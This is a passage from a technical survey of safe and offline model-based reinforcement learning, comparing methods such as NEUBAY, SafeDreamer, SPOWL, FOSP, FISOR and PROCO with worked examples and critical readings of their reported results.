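Longer rollouts would also have helped in the corridor. With a rollout of k steps, the false value of 20 is k positions away and counts for 20 × 0.9^k at the start. With seven steps that is 9.6, less than the 10 for staying, so an agent at the start would stay. Ni and colleagues build on this idea. With γ = 0.99, the critic's final guess keeps 95% of its weight in a target based on a five-step rollout, but less than 1% in one based on 500 steps. The rest of the target comes from imagined rewards, which they expect to be more accurate than the guess if the model generalises well.

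Their method, NEUBAY, also aims for a different objective. Pessimistic methods can be understood as preparing for the worst model that is consistent with the data, while a Bayesian method maximises the average return over all plausible models:

$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi, m)\big]$$

Suppose that overtaking has a return of 10 in nine of ten plausible models and −50 in the tenth, while staying in lane has a return of 3 in all of them. A Bayesian policy overtakes because the average return is 4, while a policy that prepares for the worst case stays in lane to avoid the possible −50.

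NEUBAY represents the plausible models with an ensemble of 100 networks. Unlike MBPO, it uses the same network for a whole rollout, so each rollout takes place in one consistent version of the world. Because the policy has a memory of what has happened so far, it can learn to adapt to the version it is in, and after training it can adapt to the real environment in the same way.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is roughly ten times as large for the second, so an agent with a strong penalty on uncertainty always plays the first. The Bayesian agent tries the second machine briefly and then stays with whichever seems better. It therefore loses only a little if the second machine is worse, but gains a lot if it is better.

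Long rollouts are useful only if the model's errors don't ruin them. NEUBAY normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In the test that Ni and colleagues show in detail, predictions made without normalisation began to diverge after about ten steps. NEUBAY also stops a rollout as soon as the uncertainty of any single step exceeds the highest value in the dataset. TATU applies a similar limit to the total uncertainty accumulated over a rollout, so its rollouts end much sooner. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

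Cutting these rollouts short sharply reduced performance. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL running and hopping tasks when rollouts stopped at the dataset's maximum uncertainty. The average fell to 45.1 when they stopped at the 99th percentile, and to 22.5 at the 90th. In the failed runs, the critic's estimates were far above the returns the policies earned. This supports the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues, and it means that a method with short rollouts will probably fail if its designer removes the penalty.

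### When is pessimism the better choice?

NEUBAY averages 80.1 on those tasks, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. It trails the best pessimistic model-based methods by more on the other three benchmarks, scoring 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, whose data come from less varied behaviour; 21.1 against 28.1 on control of a robotic hand; and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes. It set a new best average on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

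The type of data explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Poor but varied behaviour leaves room for improvement and gives the model varied examples to learn from. When nearly all the data follow one competent routine, the model has little data on the alternatives, so averaging over its predictions is a weak basis for leaving that routine.

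Ni and colleagues also added MOPO's penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. Small penalties left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at about 80, while the largest cut it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one Hopper dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, every penalty they tried made the results much worse, so narrow coverage alone does not guarantee that pessimism will help. They tuned each method's settings by testing policies in the true environment, as is usual in offline benchmarks, but a hospital or carmaker could not do this safely.

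These scores understate the safety case for pessimism because they measure average return, and a method with a high average can still train unreliably. On one Walker2d dataset, NEUBAY set a record score of 106.4, but with a standard deviation of 23.0 across six training runs. The previous best method scored 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so someone who has to deploy a single policy might reasonably choose it instead.

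The slot-machine argument also depends on a bad trial doing little harm. A Bayesian policy resolves its uncertainty by acting in the real environment, so it may try an action that nobody recorded, and a car that tests whether it can stop in time may crash. Averaging over plausible models can discourage such a test if some of them predict the crash, since a terrible enough outcome in a few models can outweigh the gains in all the others. But an ensemble trained on crash-free driving may contain no model that predicts one. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation after training, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

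## How does an imagined accident change what the policy does?

Pessimism keeps a policy away from situations that the model's training data covers poorly, but it doesn't identify which of the well-covered situations are harmful. For that, the model has to predict the safety cost, which it can learn to do if some recorded trajectories contain violations. An imagined accident is then a rollout in which the predicted cost rises above zero, and it affects the policy only through the training objective. That objective can either penalize cost with an adjustable weight or penalize unsafe states so heavily that no reward can make up for them.

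### A price that rises until the policy complies

The constrained problem is to maximise return while keeping the expected cost within a limit b:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here J_r is the policy's expected return and J_c is its expected sum of future costs. The usual method folds the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

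The multiplier sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of expected cost. It rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls, but never below zero, once the policy is within it. OASIS weights cost this way in its final stage.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, apply the method inside a latent world model based on DreamerV3. One version trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps that start from recorded observations. The model predicts the reward and cost of each step, and two critics estimate the reward and cost still to come after the last one. If Δ is the expected cost minus the limit, the update subtracts a penalty from the objective and then adjusts the price:

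$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \mu\Delta)$$

The coefficient μ sets how fast the price moves. (The penalty has a different form when the new price would be negative.)

Suppose a car is approaching a queue and its current policy always presses on. In the model, pressing on has a return of 12 and a cost of 5, while braking has a return of 8 and no cost. With a limit of 2, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, one update goes as follows:

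1. The imagined rollouts have an expected cost of 5, so Δ = 3.
2. The penalty is 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.4. Its slope is λ + μΔ = 1.1, so the update treats each extra unit of cost as a loss of 1.1 units of reward.
3. At that price, pressing on is worth 12 − 1.1 × 5 = 6.5 and braking is worth 8. The update therefore makes braking more likely.
4. The multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1.1.

At the old price of 0.5, pressing on would have been worth 9.5 and the policy would have had no reason to change.

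If the policy brakes so often that its expected cost drops below the limit of 2, λ falls again. The balance point is λ = 0.8, where braking and pressing on are both worth 8. There the policy presses on and hits the queue in 40% of approaches, which puts its expected cost at the limit (0.4 × 5 = 2). This is the best policy that the limit allows.

A designer who cannot accept crashes therefore needs a cost limit close to zero. With a limit of exactly zero, a planner may reject every plan, because a learned cost model predicts small positive costs even for completely safe states. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 2 per episode for tasks with camera images and report that the final costs were usually close to zero.

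The penalty weight also depends on whether the cost is predicted by the model or measured in real episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 2 and the model predicts a cost of 1 where the real cost is 5. The penalty weight then falls while the policy continues to crash. Another version of SafeDreamer avoids this by using the cost of each real episode to set the weight. Offline training can't do the same because it collects no new episodes. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), for example, takes both its rollouts and their safety estimates from a DreamerV3 model trained on an offline driving dataset.

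### A penalty that no reward can outweigh

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) does not allow reward to offset a safety violation. An engineer supplies a rule that identifies unsafe states, such as a gap of zero between two cars. When an imagined rollout reaches an unsafe state, it stays there for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step. This resembles MOReL's HALT state, except that danger triggers it instead of uncertainty.

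To find out how large C must be, suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Suppose also that a violation always follows within H steps of entering an infeasible state. An action that leads to an unsafe or infeasible state can then collect the highest reward for at most H steps before the penalty begins. Full reward for ever would be worth r_max/(1 − γ). From step H onwards, the agent loses that reward and pays C as well, so the action's return cannot exceed

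$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,(r_{\max} + C)}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations for ever. Even if it earns the lowest reward at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is worse whenever its best case is below this, which gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Above this threshold, the policy with the highest return always takes a safe action if there is one.

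With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. A penalty as small as 0.11 can be enough because it continues forever. Ten steps at full reward are worth 9.6 after discounting, and the endless penalty that follows subtracts 9.9. A lower discount factor raises the threshold sharply when the violation is far off. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the threshold is about 37,600, because such a distant penalty is discounted to almost nothing.

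For a car that never exceeds 72 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², H is 25 steps, the 2.5 seconds it needs to stop. The threshold is then 0.29. The rollout should ideally last at least H steps, so that it includes the collision. In their experiments with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better.

### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

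The inequality protects the policy only in the world where it trains. In the earlier example, the model overestimates the car's braking, so the imagined car stops just short of the queue. The rollout never reaches an unsafe state, so the penalty never applies, however large C is.

Thomas and colleagues recover a guarantee by having the model predict a set of possible next states and judging each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, this worst-case value cannot exceed the true value. An action whose worst-case value is at least r_min/(1 − γ) is therefore safe, and where such an action exists, the policy will choose a safe one. But far from the data, the set may have to be so wide that no action meets this threshold.

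Their working algorithm, SMBPO, does not meet these conditions. It adds the penalty to MBPO and uses an ensemble, but nothing ensures that the ensemble's predictions include the true outcome. It also averages the predictions instead of taking the worst one, because averaging worked better. They suspect that using the worst case was too cautious and limited exploration.

The evidence for SMBPO is therefore experimental. On four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or hitting the ground head first, SMBPO matched or exceeded the reward of four model-free safe RL methods, with a fraction of their violations. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

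### Low costs at the end of training

SafeDreamer's tests used simulated robots and cars. Five of the tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On these tasks, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, and scored 94.3% lower on safety violations.

In a car-racing game where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a reward of 775 and a cost of 580. SafeDreamer had a reward of 763 and a cost of 0.04, so it avoided almost all skidding and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a Formula One track with barriers, it lost about 21% of the reward, which fell from 32.2 to 25.3 as the cost fell from 56.4 to 0.4.

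In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the policy reached its destination in all ten tests, compared with 72% for a standard method with a penalty in its reward. It still spent an average of 2.2 steps per trip in a collision or off the road, down from 14.1. The policy was trained and tested on the same road.

Besides training a policy in imagination, SafeDreamer can plan in the model before each real action. It compares many action sequences and discards those whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed limit. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found such a limit hard to choose. When the planner used long-term cost estimates, a low limit stopped the agent from exploring, while a high one led to many more violations.

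SPOWL compares plans with a policy that it trains using a multiplier. It prefers three-step plans with a predicted return at least as high as the policy's average and a predicted cost no higher than the policy's average. The agent carries out a plan only if the critics score its first action at least as well as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

The table shows the results after five million steps in Safety-Gymnasium. The first two numbers are the reward and cost per episode at the end of training, and the third is the cost per 10,000 steps *during* training. TD-MPC2 is a model-based method that ignores cost.

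| Task (reward / final cost / training cost) | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 / 133 | 12.0 / 10.3 / 160 | 27.5 / 52.3 / 515 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 / 280 | 5.2 / 0 / 221 | 27.4 / 179.0 / 1,641 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 / 113 | 6.6 / 0 / 127 | 34.8 / 51.2 / 563 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 / 286 | 1.1 / 0 / 260 | 27.9 / 72.6 / 659 |

On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, SPOWL's final cost was about 97% lower than TD-MPC2's, and it kept at least 90% of TD-MPC2's reward. On PointGoal2, it kept only half the reward. SafeDreamer's zero-cost results are less impressive than they look, because an agent that stands still also has no cost, and SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on DoggoGoal1.

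The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer because Latyshev and colleagues ran it on numerical sensor readings instead of camera images. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeDreamer, using images, had a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 on PointGoal1 after half a million steps.

### Violations during training

SMBPO, SafeDreamer and SPOWL all train online, so they cause real violations while they learn. On PointGoal1, SPOWL incurs 133 units of cost per 10,000 steps, which adds up to about 66,500 over all of training, about a quarter of TD-MPC2's total. Its final policy has a cost of only 1.5 per episode. These violations occurred in a simulator, but the same procedure on a physical robot would cause physical collisions.

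An agent that ends up with a safe policy may not have learned it safely. On DoggoGoal1, CPO, an older method without a world model, finished with no reward and no cost but accumulated 224 units of cost per 10,000 steps during training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can violate constraints early in training and name this as a problem for future work.

Offline training causes no new violations because the agent does not act in the real environment. Any violations happen while the data is being collected or after the policy is deployed.

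### FOSP: offline training, then practice on the real task

FOSP, by Cao and colleagues, first trains offline and then continues with a limited amount of real experience. In the offline stage, it trains a world model that also predicts cost, again based on DreamerV3, and uses 15-step imagined rollouts to train separate critics for reward and cost. It limits overestimation by basing the critics' targets on networks that estimate the value of states without considering particular actions.

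Another network estimates u, the probability that the policy will avoid every violation from the current state onwards. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, but gives each one a weight:

$$w = u\,e^{\beta A_r} + (1-u)\,e^{-\beta A_c}$$

Here the advantages A_r and A_c measure how much more reward and cost the action is expected to bring than the policy's usual behaviour. In safe states, an additional penalty, scaled by a multiplier, pushes the expected cost towards zero.

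Suppose β is 10, as in the experiments, and accelerating has an advantage of 0.1 in both reward and cost, while braking has −0.1 in both. If the car is certain to stay safe (u = 1), accelerating has a weight of 2.7 and braking 0.4. If u is only 0.2, accelerating has a weight of 0.8 and braking 2.2. An imagined accident raises the cost critic's estimate for the actions that led to it, so the policy imitates those actions less where u is low.

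In the second stage, FOSP freezes the offline policy and starts training a new one in the real environment. Each policy generates an action at each step, and FOSP chooses one at random, giving a higher probability to the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. The offline policy can therefore still control the agent early in the new policy's training.

The simulated tests used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images. Each dataset had 600 trajectories, 200 each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and random actions. The table gives the reward and cost per episode, averaged over five runs.

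| Task (reward / cost) | DreamerV3, offline | SafeDreamer, offline | FOSP, offline | FOSP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 17.4 / 82.3 | 12.7 / 1.5 | 18.7 / 1.4 | 21.5 / 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 15.1 / 167.7 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 14.7 / 9.5 | 18.1 / 2.1 |
| PointPush1 | 2.3 / 30.9 | 1.3 / 17.8 | 4.0 / 18.1 | 13.2 / 0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.5 / 367.1 | 3.6 / 8.6 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 16.7 / 231.0 | 6.9 / 0.7 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 14.5 / 0.07 |

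The offline columns are the most direct evidence that predicted costs can make an offline policy safer. Averaged over the five tasks, FOSP had 96% less cost than DreamerV3 and only 9% less reward. SafeDreamer's average cost was almost the same as FOSP's (7.8 against 7.6), so FOSP's advantage before fine-tuning was its higher reward. Neither method came close to zero cost on PointPush1 or PointButton1 until it was fine-tuned in the real environment.

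This result depends on a dataset with many violations. When Cao and colleagues used only safe trajectories, the model learned to predict zero cost everywhere and the policy ignored hazards. With only unsafe trajectories, the policy became too cautious to do the task.

Fine-tuning lowered the cost per episode within 20,000 steps on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, PointGoal1, the cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 after 20,000 steps, then fell to 0.3 by 100,000. The offline stage gave the agent a better start. Without it, FOSP had a reward of 14.7 and a cost of 2.7 on PointGoal1 after 500,000 real steps, compared with 21.5 and 0.2 with it.

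### A robot arm among new obstacles

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a physical robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. They steered the arm by hand to record 200 trajectories, and it touched an obstacle in 50 of them. After offline training, they gave the arm three new versions of the task, with differently shaped obstacles, a different target or more obstacles, and fine-tuned it for 40 rounds on each.

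In one of these tasks, the policy collided in 50% of tests before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 40% to 65%. In another, the collision rate fell from 60% to 40% and then 20%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. Each percentage comes from only 20 tests, so a measured collision rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 44%.

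The arm became safer but still hit things. Cao and colleagues write that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero constraint violations, but their own collision rates contradict this. The offline policy did not transfer well either. Before fine-tuning, it hit something in at least half the tests in both tasks. In a separate simulated test with a very different background, the agent recognised neither the hazards nor the goal.

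Fine-tuning is practical here because a bump from a slow arm does little damage. The 50 recorded collisions used to train the model to recognize violations were practical to collect for the same reason, but a carmaker could not collect its data this way.

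## How can a policy learn about dangers that its data do not contain?

FOSP learned to recognise collisions because its training data contained some. Other datasets contain none because the people collecting them step in before an accident happens. A world model could simulate the missing accidents, but this conflicts with pessimism, because uncertainty penalties such as MOPO's keep a policy away from situations that the data do not cover, including those accidents.

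A policy that stays within its data can still be unsafe, because the data can include infeasible states, where an accident is already unavoidable. The model has low uncertainty about these states, so a penalty on uncertainty does not keep the policy away from them.

### An accident that the record leaves out

Suppose a cart is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. Under full braking it covers 4t − t² metres in t seconds, so it hits the wall after 1 second, still moving at 2 metres per second. The cart's state is therefore already infeasible when it is 3 metres from the wall, even though it has not hit anything yet.

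*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how dangerous states can appear in data that contain no accidents. When a robot comes close to an obstacle during data collection, someone intervenes and the recording stops. For example, the data may show a cart that approached a wall at speed, earned its reward and never hit anything, but not the intervention that prevented the collision. The trained policy will have to act without such interventions.

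### Measuring feasibility

Recognising such states is the purpose of FISOR, one of the methods that OASIS was compared with. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, define the danger of a state as the worst violation that follows under the best possible policy:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t)$$

As before, h is positive in unsafe states. If V_h* is positive, the state is infeasible. FISOR estimates this value with a danger critic Q_h, whose target is

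$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

This critic passes the worst value along a trajectory back to earlier states, so the values of the states that led to a collision still reflect it. A reward critic instead adds up the rewards along the trajectory.

Let h be −1 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, and let each step last a tenth of a second. The cart's best action is to brake, but it still collides ten steps later. The value of braking is −1 + 2γ¹⁰, or 0.81 with γ = 0.99. Every other action leads to a collision sooner and has a higher value, so all the values are positive and the critic correctly classifies the state as infeasible.

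Without the collisions, every state in the data has h = −1, and every target is (1 − γ)(−1) + γ(−1) = −1. The critic therefore assigns the same value to the speeding cart as to a parked one.

The minimum over actions in the target causes the same problem as the maximum in Q-learning, because the critic may underestimate the danger of an action that is not in the data. FISOR therefore fits V_h to the recorded actions only, with an asymmetric squared error. In its standard setting, values of Q_h below V_h count nine times as much as values above it. If half the recorded actions in a state have a danger of −1 and half have a danger of 1, the fitted value is −0.8 instead of the average, 0. FISOR counts this state as feasible because some of the recorded actions are safe.

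The policy then imitates recorded actions according to two rules. In a feasible state, it favours actions that earn more reward than usual and ignores any with a positive danger value. In an infeasible state, it disregards reward and favours actions that reduce future violation. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second rule, the normalised cost on CarGoal2 rose from 0.33 to 5.46. With both rules, and with unsafe trajectories in its data, FISOR stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks they tested.

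### PROCO generates the missing violations

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, supplies an algorithm like FISOR with imagined violations:

1. Train seven networks on the recorded transitions and keep the five that best predict held-out data.
2. Have a language model write a cost function, a short program that reads the robot's measurements and returns 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
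3. Relabel all the recorded states with this function.
4. Run branched rollouts with the current policy, adding random noise to its actions so that they vary more.
5. Keep the rollouts that contain a violation and discard the rest.
6. Train the danger critic on the recorded and the imagined transitions.
7. Train the reward critic and the policy on the recorded transitions alone.

For an imagined transition, the danger critic's target uses the worst of the ensemble's predictions:

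$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} V_h(s')\Big\}$$

Here T̂(s, a) is the set of next states that the networks predict. Suppose the five predictions for the cart have danger values of −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.2. PROCO uses the highest value, 0.2, so it treats the action as dangerous even if only one network predicts an infeasible state. Likewise, the cost labels mark an imagined step as unsafe if any of the five predicted states is unsafe.

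PROCO's pessimism differs from MOReL's. If the networks disagree about where the cart will be, but every predicted position is safe, MOReL may still send the rollout to its HALT state. PROCO adds no danger in that case, so its rollouts can go beyond the data and try actions that nobody took. PROCO eases the conflict between pessimism and simulated danger by using these rollouts to train the danger critic but not the policy. In the last step, the policy learns only from recorded transitions, which keeps it within the data.

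All of this requires the model to predict violations it has never seen, and it is uncertain whether it can. However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful robot demonstrations still generated failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target.

### A cost function written by a language model

A world model can predict that the gap to the wall will be zero without indicating that this is dangerous. FOSP learned from recorded violations which outcomes are dangerous. PROCO instead takes this definition from a written description. It gives a language model an explanation of each measurement, a statement of the constraint, and an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the constraint requires.

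Xue and colleagues check the resulting function in two ways. It must flag every one of up to 100 recorded unsafe transitions set aside for this purpose. It must also flag between 10% and 30% of the safe data, so that it is strict but not too strict. If the function fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

In the Push2 task, the robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch the pillars. The first function flagged hazards within 0.3 metres and pillars within 0.45, which covered only 2% of the safe data. The second widened these distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40% of it. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

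The check on unsafe data revealed a less obvious problem in Walker2dVelocity, where a two-legged robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. A function with its threshold set 5% below that limit missed two of the 100 unsafe transitions, possibly because the robot moved faster during a step than at its end, when speed was measured. A 10% margin still missed one, so the language model raised the margin to 15%.

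Language models had written cost functions before PROCO. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) improved such functions by briefly training a policy with each candidate and scoring the policy's performance. This works in a simulator, but each round of scoring could cause accidents on a physical robot, whereas PROCO's checks need only recorded data.

The safety of the final policy depends heavily on these checks. Without them, the average cost in the main experiments was 1.45, compared with 0.60 after up to ten revisions. The cost also varied with the language model, from 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could replace the language model, writing the function and revising it in the same way.

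The procedure has two limitations. It uses a few real violations, although only to check the cost function, and flagging 10% to 30% of the data is a tuning choice with no basis in physics. If the operators kept well away from every obstacle, a function that flags even a tenth of their data will flag harmless states.

### Why a wider danger zone helps

Suppose the cost function treats any position within 1 metre of the wall as unsafe. The braking cart now violates the constraint after travelling 2 metres, which takes 2 − √2, or about 0.59, seconds instead of 1 second. With time steps of a tenth of a second, the model has to predict six steps instead of ten.

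The danger critic is also more accurate when the violation is nearer, because discounting weakens a distant one. With γ = 0.9, the value of braking is −1 + 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = −0.30 when the collision is ten steps away, so the critic wrongly classifies the state as feasible. At six steps, the value is 0.06, and the critic correctly classifies the state as infeasible.

Xue and colleagues prove that the danger critic assigns a positive value to every action in every infeasible state if three conditions hold. First, each infeasible state must lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, whatever the actions. Second, for every state and action, one of the ensemble's predictions must match the real dynamics. Third, γ must be high enough, which for the cart means above 0.93 with the narrow zone and 0.89 with the wide one.

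They acknowledge that learned models rarely meet the second condition. A further theorem replaces it with a limit δ on the model's average error per step. If the expected violation is greatest after t steps, the danger value is at least

$$(1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^{t}\,t\,K\,\delta$$

Here h_min is the value of h in safe states, and K limits how much the expected h can change when the predicted states shift. K is 2 when h runs from −1 to 1. The last term is the damage that model errors can do, and it grows with the number of steps. For the cart with γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a positive value at ten steps only if δ is below 0.045. At six steps, δ can be as high as 0.078.

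The wider zone also makes the policy unnecessarily cautious in some safe states. At 4 metres per second and 4.5 metres from the wall, the cart can stop with half a metre to spare. The critic now classifies this state as infeasible because the cart would stop inside the zone.

### Imagined data for danger only

PROCO uses imagined transitions to train only the danger critic, not the reward critic or the policy. The reward critic therefore can't learn from a wrong prediction that driving through a wall earns a high reward. PROCO also limits the harm from model errors by keeping only the rollouts that contain a violation. If the model lets the cart stop too easily, the resulting rollout is safe and PROCO discards it, so the danger critic can't learn from it that the situation is harmless. PROCO does keep the false alarms that arise when the model brakes the cart too weakly.

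A third theorem formalises this without assuming anything about the size of the model's error. For every recorded state, the danger value with PROCO is either above zero or at least as high as the value without it. False violations can make a feasible state look infeasible, but they can't make PROCO miss an infeasible state that the original algorithm had recognised.

The proof assumes that γ is close enough to 1 and that V_h is a quantile of the danger values. A quantile depends only on how many values lie on either side of it, but the asymmetric squared error that PROCO uses also depends on their size, so the theorem describes the algorithm only approximately. The theorem also concerns the danger estimate, not the violations the policy later commits. If false alarms make every action in a state look dangerous, the policy chooses the one that looks least dangerous, which may be the wrong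 one.

### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Twelve are navigation tasks of the kind used to test FOSP. In the other five, a robot earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from the training sets and added PROCO to FISOR and two other safe offline algorithms, LSPC and CAPS. The table gives averages over three training runs per task. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, which corresponds to 10 units of cost per episode.

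| Algorithm | Cost, without → with PROCO | Reward, without → with PROCO | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |

Plain imitation of the safe data had an average cost of 4.44 and was not safe on any task, so training on data without violations is not enough to make a policy safe. FISOR did far worse because its critic predicted no danger anywhere, which left the policy free to pursue reward.

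The paper reports safety improvements of over 400% for all three algorithms, including 1,011% for FISOR, but a cost can't fall by more than 100%. These figures appear to be the drop in normalised cost multiplied by 100, since FISOR's cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, a drop of 10.10. The relative reductions are still large, at 79% for LSPC, 86% for CAPS and 94% for FISOR.

The algorithms are meant to avoid all violations, but results that count as "safe" can still include some. An average cost of 0.60 means about six units of cost per episode. On three of the 15 safe tasks the cost was between 0.93 and 0.99, and at least on CarPush1 it varied so much between training runs that some of them probably exceeded the limit.

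PROCO reduced FISOR's reward by 72%. On nine of the 17 tasks, the reward was below 0.1 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. Some of these tasks are hard to do safely in any case. When Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on nine of the same 17 tasks with plenty of unsafe data, it averaged a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0.35. PROCO averages 0.15 and 0.36 on those tasks. The comparison is rough because the two papers may scale rewards differently, but it suggests that PROCO can be about as safe without violations in its data as FISOR is with them, while earning about half the reward.

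Adding PROCO raised the cost in three of the 51 comparisons. In Walker2dVelocity, the cost rose from 0 to 2.08 for LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS. In HopperVelocity, it rose from 2.19 to 5.86 for LSPC. Xue and colleagues conclude from their third theorem that a policy trained with PROCO will be no less safe than one trained without it. These results don't support that conclusion, although the LSPC figures vary widely between runs.

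The PROCO paper also compared its danger critic with that of a FISOR version trained on many unsafe samples. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR critic classified it as unsafe, and when the two disagreed, PROCO's was usually the more cautious. This is encouraging, but the FISOR critic was itself a learned estimate.

### How much does the world model contribute?

The next table shows what happened when Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of the FISOR version at a time.

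| Version | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No world model, only relabelled data | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No relabelling of recorded data | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No noise in the rollouts | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| No instruction to be strict | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checks on the cost function | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Imagined data used for all training | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Without a world model, PROCO only relabels the recorded data, and its cost is still 88% below FISOR's 10.70. Some recorded states lie inside the widened danger zone, and the critic can learn from them which states lead there. Most of the reduction in cost therefore does not require imagined trajectories. Relabelling is not essential either, since the cost was 1.01 without it. Both versions use the written cost function.

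The world model does make a practical difference. Judged by the limit of 1, full PROCO is safe on 15 tasks, compared with nine without relabelling and only seven without the world model. The last row supports using imagined data for danger only. When the reward critic and the policy also trained on it, the cost hardly changed but the reward fell by almost two thirds.

PROCO's main experiments also used one-step rollouts, which are much shorter than the theory might suggest. Each round drew 50,000 recorded states ten times, producing up to 500,000 imagined transitions before filtering. One step moves the cart from 3 metres from the wall to about 2.6, still well outside the 1-metre danger zone, so PROCO discards that rollout. The critic therefore has to learn about the danger by bootstrapping from transitions nearer the wall. If the recording always stops at 3 metres, there may be no such transitions,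 and the critic has to generalise.

Longer rollouts would reach the wall, but they made the results worse. Over all 17 tasks, the average cost rose from 0.60 with one step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. Nearly all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the cost rose from 0.79 with one step to 6.18 with five. In the speed-limit tasks it rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the model, which is fairly accurate for running robots but performs poorly in navigation, where it must predict readings such as the distances to surrounding objects. The result also shows the limits of the third theorem, because the policies became less safe even though longer rollouts can add only violations to the danger critic's data.

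### When unsafe data are available

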